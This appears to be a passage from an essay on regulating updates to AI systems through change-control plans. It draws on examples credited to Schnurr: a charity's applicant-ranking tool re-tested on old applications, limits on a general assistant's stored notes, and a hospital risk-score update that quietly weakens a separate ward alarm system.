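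A plan could still suit the ranking tool, because the tool has one task and the charity could test it on old applications. The plan might allow new editions of the handbook and newer models, but forbid notes about applicants' characters. After each change, the charity would have the tool rank the same 200 old applications again, with some names swapped, and stop using it if the order changed by more than an agreed amount.

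Such a plan is much harder to write for a general assistant, which has no single task and, as Schnurr notes, no assessed starting point for comparison. A developer could set limits for a few behaviours, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and test every new checkpoint against them. That would work for updates like Cursor's, but not for notes that change after every conversation. A plan for notes would have to limit what the software may store, whose words it may store and for how long.

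Even a good plan for updating one system can miss harm that the update causes in others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a separate system on the ward uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The maker of the scoring software updates it within an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system's designers tested it with the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. An assistant that passes its answers to other programs could cause the same problem, and its maker may not know which programs those are.
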